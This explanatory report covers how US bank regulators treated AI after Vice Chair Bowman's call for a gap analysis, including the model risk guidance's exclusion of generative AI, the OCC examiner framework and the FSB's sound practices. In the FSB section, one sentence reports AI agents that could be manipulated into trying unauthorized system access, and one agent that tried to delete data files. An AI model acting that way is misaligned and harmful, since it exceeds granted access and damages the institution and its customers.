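On 29 September, she spoke to smaller banks at the Community Bank Cyber Workshop (*Opening remarks by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman*, 2026). According to Campbell's *Bowman* (2026) in American Banker, she wanted boards and managers to be active in preventing cyber incidents, and supervisors to tailor their oversight to a bank's size and complexity. Tailoring spares small banks costs they can't afford. But small banks often run on a supplier's software, which they can't repair themselves and which many other banks also use. An attacker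 who finds one flaw in it could break into all of them, however small they are.

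## The call for a gap analysis, the response to the speech, and what regulators did next

Bowman said in 2024 that AI "does not operate outside the existing legal and regulatory framework." She said its users must already meet requirements on fair lending, cybersecurity, data privacy, third-party risk management and copyright. A bank may face others, depending on how it uses AI.

### The rules that already apply

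At least one state has acted against an AI lender under existing law, without needing a special law about AI. In July 2025 a student loan company settled with the Massachusetts attorney general for $2.5 million after its AI model produced discriminatory outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants, according to *Response to Consultation*, a 2026 submission by Better Markets, a US group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation. The model used default rates at applicants' colleges, which counted against graduates of historically Black colleges even if their own credit was strong.

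But regulators can narrow existing law. Using a factor that looks neutral, such as a college's default rate, can hurt one group more than another, which lawyers call disparate impact. The CFPB wants its main fair lending rule to stop prohibiting disparate impact. Consumer groups and vendors have sued to block the change, and in November 2026 the CFPB asked a federal court to dismiss the case, according to the American Bankers Association's ABA Banking Journal.

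Bowman's five requirements also differ in legal force. A bank that breaks fair lending, privacy or copyright law can face lawsuits or penalties. Third-party risk management is largely governed by supervisory guidance, as is model risk, which she also cited as a risk that existing frameworks cover. Agencies can rewrite guidance far more easily than Congress can change a statute, and in 2026 they replaced one of these two sets of guidance and proposed to replace the other.

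### Two principles for regulators

Bowman said regulators should understand AI before they consider whether and how to change their approach to it, and that they should be open to its adoption. She said she applies these two principles to innovation in general.

Regulators need expert staff to understand AI. Bowman said that they often play "catch-up" with innovative banks, that much of the work on AI happens far outside banking, and that the Fed competes with private industry for the same limited pool of talent. An examiner who doesn't know that a language model may answer the same question differently when asked again, for example, might accept a test in which the supplier asked each question only once. Bowman wanted regulators to make expertise a priority but proposed no budget or hiring target.

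Bowman said that openness depends on banks and regulators communicating candidly. A bank that expects its examiner to forbid an experiment has a reason not to mention it. She suggested technology agnosticism as a way to put openness into practice.

As Bowman worded her first principle, regulators should understand AI before they change their approach, whether by adding rules or relaxing existing ones. The principle is usually used to argue for waiting before adding rules.

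### What she asked of the gap analysis

Near the end of the speech, Bowman called for a gap analysis, her most concrete request. She wanted it to determine whether any "regulatory gaps or blind spots" might call for new rules, and whether the existing rules do their job well. The second question could also lead regulators to remove a rule that is poorly suited to AI.

Bowman did not say who should do the gap analysis, how, or by when. The choice of who does it matters because no single agency oversees everything on her list. The Fed can judge whether its own guidance suits a language model, but the CFPB writes the main fair lending rule and courts settle copyright disputes. The five agencies that asked the public about AI in 2021 could have done the analysis jointly, or FSOC could have coordinated it.

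A workable method would identify, for each use of AI, what could go wrong, which rules apply, whether they are binding, and whether they prevent the harm or only deal with it afterwards. Suppose a bank rents a generative AI chatbot from a supplier, and a customer asks it about a $10,000 loan over three years. The chatbot gives the interest rate as 7%, but the bank charges 11%. The customer expects to pay about $309 a month but will owe about $327, a difference of roughly $670 over the loan.

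| Requirement | How it bears on the false rate | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Truth in Lending Act | The bank must disclose the true rate in writing before the customer signs | Yes |
| Ban on deceptive practices | It covers false statements likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something important, even if nobody meant to deceive | Yes |
| Fair lending law | It applies if the chatbot treats some customers worse because of, say, their national origin | Yes |
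| Privacy and data security rules | They protect what the customer types but don't concern the rate | Yes |
| Third-party risk guidance | The bank should vet the supplier and monitor its work | No |
| Model risk guidance | Since April 2026 it has excluded generative AI | No |

Copyright law doesn't help the customer either, though it may limit the text that the supplier can use to train the model.

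Under guidance that the agencies proposed in September 2026, banks would remain liable for what their suppliers do when performing regulated banking activities, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The loan papers should reveal the true rate, and the bank may have to compensate people the chatbot misled, so the law treats the customer fairly well. A customer who turned down a 9% loan elsewhere because of the chatbot's answer is in a weaker position, since that loss is harder to prove.

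The bigger gap is in prevention. None of the binding rules in the table sets a maximum error rate for a chatbot or requires the bank to retest it when the supplier changes the underlying model. An examiner could call a careless launch unsafe or unsound, but that standard is so general that the bank would have to guess how much testing is enough. It is also unclear how far bank regulators' powers extend to the company that built the language model if the bank's only contract is with the firm that turned it into a chatbot. Even if Bowman is right that AI isn't exempt from the law, gaps like these remain, and they are a good reason to do the analysis she wanted.

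### How the press and the industry responded

Early coverage differed mainly in emphasis. Bloomberg's *Fed's Bowman Says Regulators Shouldn't Rush to Contain AI* (2024) led with her warning against constraining useful technologies and quoted her line that "we need not rush to regulate." American Banker led with her support for openness and for judging each use by its risk. Neither mentioned her call for a gap analysis, which the ABA Banking Journal quoted in full.

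FedFin's *Daily Briefing* (2024), from a Washington consulting firm, described the policy as balanced and Bowman as not "an unalloyed AI fan." The briefing also listed money laundering among the threats she thought AI could help catch, but the text of her speech doesn't mention it.

Vixio's *'We Need Not Rush To Regulate AI', Says Fed Governor Bowman* (2024) presented her as favoring a wait-and-see approach. That fits her view of new rules, but she wanted regulators to hire experts and look for gaps in the meantime. Vixio also reported that she had called for the Federal Reserve to do the gap analysis, but she said only that "we need" one, and "we" could mean regulators in general.

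Vixio added evidence on dependence on suppliers, which Bowman had covered in one sentence. In a British survey published that month, the three largest providers accounted for 73% of cloud computing, 44% of models and 33% of data. A third of all AI uses came from outside firms, up from 17% in 2022.

After the speech, Bowman took a question about whether AI could replace regulators' own oversight of money laundering, given recent enforcement actions against TD Bank and Bank of America. American Banker reported that she thought it "a bit premature to replace human teams with AI" but expected the technology to help those teams work more efficiently.

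None of these five pieces quoted a consumer group or a scholar. Better Markets' criticism came later and was about the 2026 policies, not the speech.

### The new guidance on model risk

No agency appears to have published the gap analysis that Bowman requested. At the FSOC roundtable in April 2026, 17 months after the speech and more than ten months after she became Vice Chair for Supervision, Bowman was still saying that regulators "should assess whether our supervisory guidance is fit for the future." The agencies had already started to rewrite their guidance, one document at a time.

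On 17 April 2026 the Fed, the OCC and the FDIC replaced the model risk guidance that the Fed and the OCC issued in 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. The definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules. Under the guidance, banks should look hardest at models whose output affects large portfolios or important decisions, and independent experts should challenge them. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

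All this fits Bowman's wish to match scrutiny to risk, except for a footnote that excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving," whatever a bank uses them for. The guidance applies when a bank estimates borrowers' chances of default with a logistic regression, but not when it has a language model produce the same estimates from the same files, even though the loans and the possible losses are identical. Bowman had warned against fixating on the technology in this way.

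She defended the exclusion by arguing that supervisors had gradually extended the old guidance beyond its original purpose. There is also the practical argument that a bank can test a credit score by comparing predicted defaults with actual ones, but a chatbot's advice has no single outcome to compare it with.

Still, the exclusion is in tension with her principle of understanding AI before changing the approach to it. Ten days after the agencies issued the guidance, she was asking which aspects of model risk management should apply to AI. A defender of the exclusion could reply that regulators who don't yet understand a technology shouldn't write detailed advice about it. The agencies promised to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, which could help them understand it, but they appear not to have done so by early December 2026.

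### Critics of the exclusion and the regulators' answer

The American Banker opinion column *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepted that the 2011 guidance was a poor fit for language models, but objected that regulators had removed a framework without replacing it. Examiners will still ask how a bank tests and monitors its AI, and the bank now has to work out an acceptable answer for itself.

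The column expressed the most concern about networks of agents, in which one agent's output becomes another's input. Suppose five agents process a loan application in turn. Each makes a mistake in 2% of cases, and none detects the others' mistakes. If the mistakes are independent, almost 10% of applications will contain at least one. The new guidance recommends assessing how models interact as well as how each one performs. A bank with such agents needs to do this, but the guidance excludes them. Better Markets saw a "live and widening gap" between banks' use of AI and its supervision.

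Regulators answered that general risk management still applies. The same footnote states that a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover, and Bowman said she expected these practices to support the adoption of generative and agentic AI. Some outside commentators partly agreed. Stanley (2026) argued in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks must face the risks even if definitive guidance is impractical. Patrick Harker (2026), a former president of the Philadelphia Fed, wrote in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already had some suitable tools.

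That answer works only if examiners can criticize a bank for poor risk management. According to the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), regulators will not criticize a bank solely for failing to follow the new model risk guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. Bowman has also directed Fed supervisors to focus on the problems that cause banks to fail. A chatbot that misstates loan rates could cost many customers $670 each without putting the bank at risk of failure.

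In October 2026 the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism of banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported that state attorneys general asked Congress to take the opposite approach to the agencies that had excluded agentic AI from their guidance.

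### What examiners now ask

By June 2026 regulators had begun asking about AI in routine examinations without waiting for new guidance, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use.

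The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners issued on 4 November, comes closest to replacing the missing guidance. Following an executive order, the OCC now calls AI "super intelligence". It defines the term as everything that fits the statutory definition Bowman quoted in 2024, plus the "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology. The addition does not help determine whether the term covers a particular program.

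The OCC (2026) describes the framework as more applicable to generative and agentic systems, since the model risk guidance already covers other kinds. It has sixteen components, including testing, human oversight, suppliers and recovery from failures. A bank may rank its systems by their possible consequences, the degree of human oversight and how much agency they have, rather than by technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that follows fixed rules but can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents.

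This is close to what Bowman proposed in 2024, with more emphasis on how much a system does without human involvement, which Hsu had stressed. Bowman returned to the theme in July 2026, when she called for lighter oversight of low-risk uses.

An examiner using the framework could ask how a bank tested a chatbot that quotes loan rates. But the framework sets no new requirements, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reported that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. This is odd, because a sensible bank will want to know what its examiner may ask and will prepare accordingly. The framework also applies only to OCC examiners, not to those at the Fed or the FDIC.

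### Guidance on outside suppliers

The agencies have not yet finished rewriting the guidance on third-party risk. In April 2026 Bowman said the guidance had been vague in its scope and application "for too long." She was less critical in 2024, when she used dependence on outside companies as an example of a risk that existing frameworks covered well.

On 11 September the Fed, the OCC, the FDIC and the NCUA proposed to replace their 2023 guidance on third-party risk management. Morrison Foerster reported that they wanted to abandon "overly broad, process-driven approaches" and let each bank fit its checks to the risks of a particular relationship. The new version would be non-binding, like the old one. After the American Bankers Association and others asked for more time, the agencies extended the comment deadline to 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend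 Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The Fed has also proposed a separate guide for the community banks it supervises.

### The Financial Stability Board's sound practices

Bowman also chairs the international Financial Stability Board's (FSB) committee on supervisory and regulatory cooperation, and she made good practice in the use of AI one of its priorities. In June 2026 the FSB asked for comments on a "menu of 12 sound practices" for financial institutions (FSB, 2026). It published the final version on 15 October, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026).

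Four practices concern the whole institution: setting a strategy, making people accountable, adding AI to existing risk management, and adapting as the technology changes. The other eight concern particular systems. An institution should assess each system's risks, choose suitable technology, keep its data accurate and secure, and understand how the system reaches its results. It should also monitor performance, keep people in charge, defend against cyberattacks and manage its suppliers. After the consultation, the FSB added material on agentic AI, documentation, transparency and third-party risks. In one case study, a large life insurer found during testing that its AI agents could be manipulated into trying to enter systems without authorization, and one agent tried to delete data files.

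The practices give banks some of the direction on generative and agentic AI that the US model risk guidance omits. But they are voluntary, and the FSB said in June that it had not developed them to address the risks of frontier models, the most advanced AI (Orrick, 2026). They also aren't a gap analysis of US rules, because they describe what institutions should do but not which of those steps the law already requires.

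Better Markets found the practices clear and comprehensive but feared that a voluntary menu "validates whatever an institution was already doing." It wanted national regulators to turn the practices into supervisory expectations "with teeth." Because practices for individual institutions can't deal with herding, it also asked the FSB to monitor the concentration of models, data and suppliers across the financial system.
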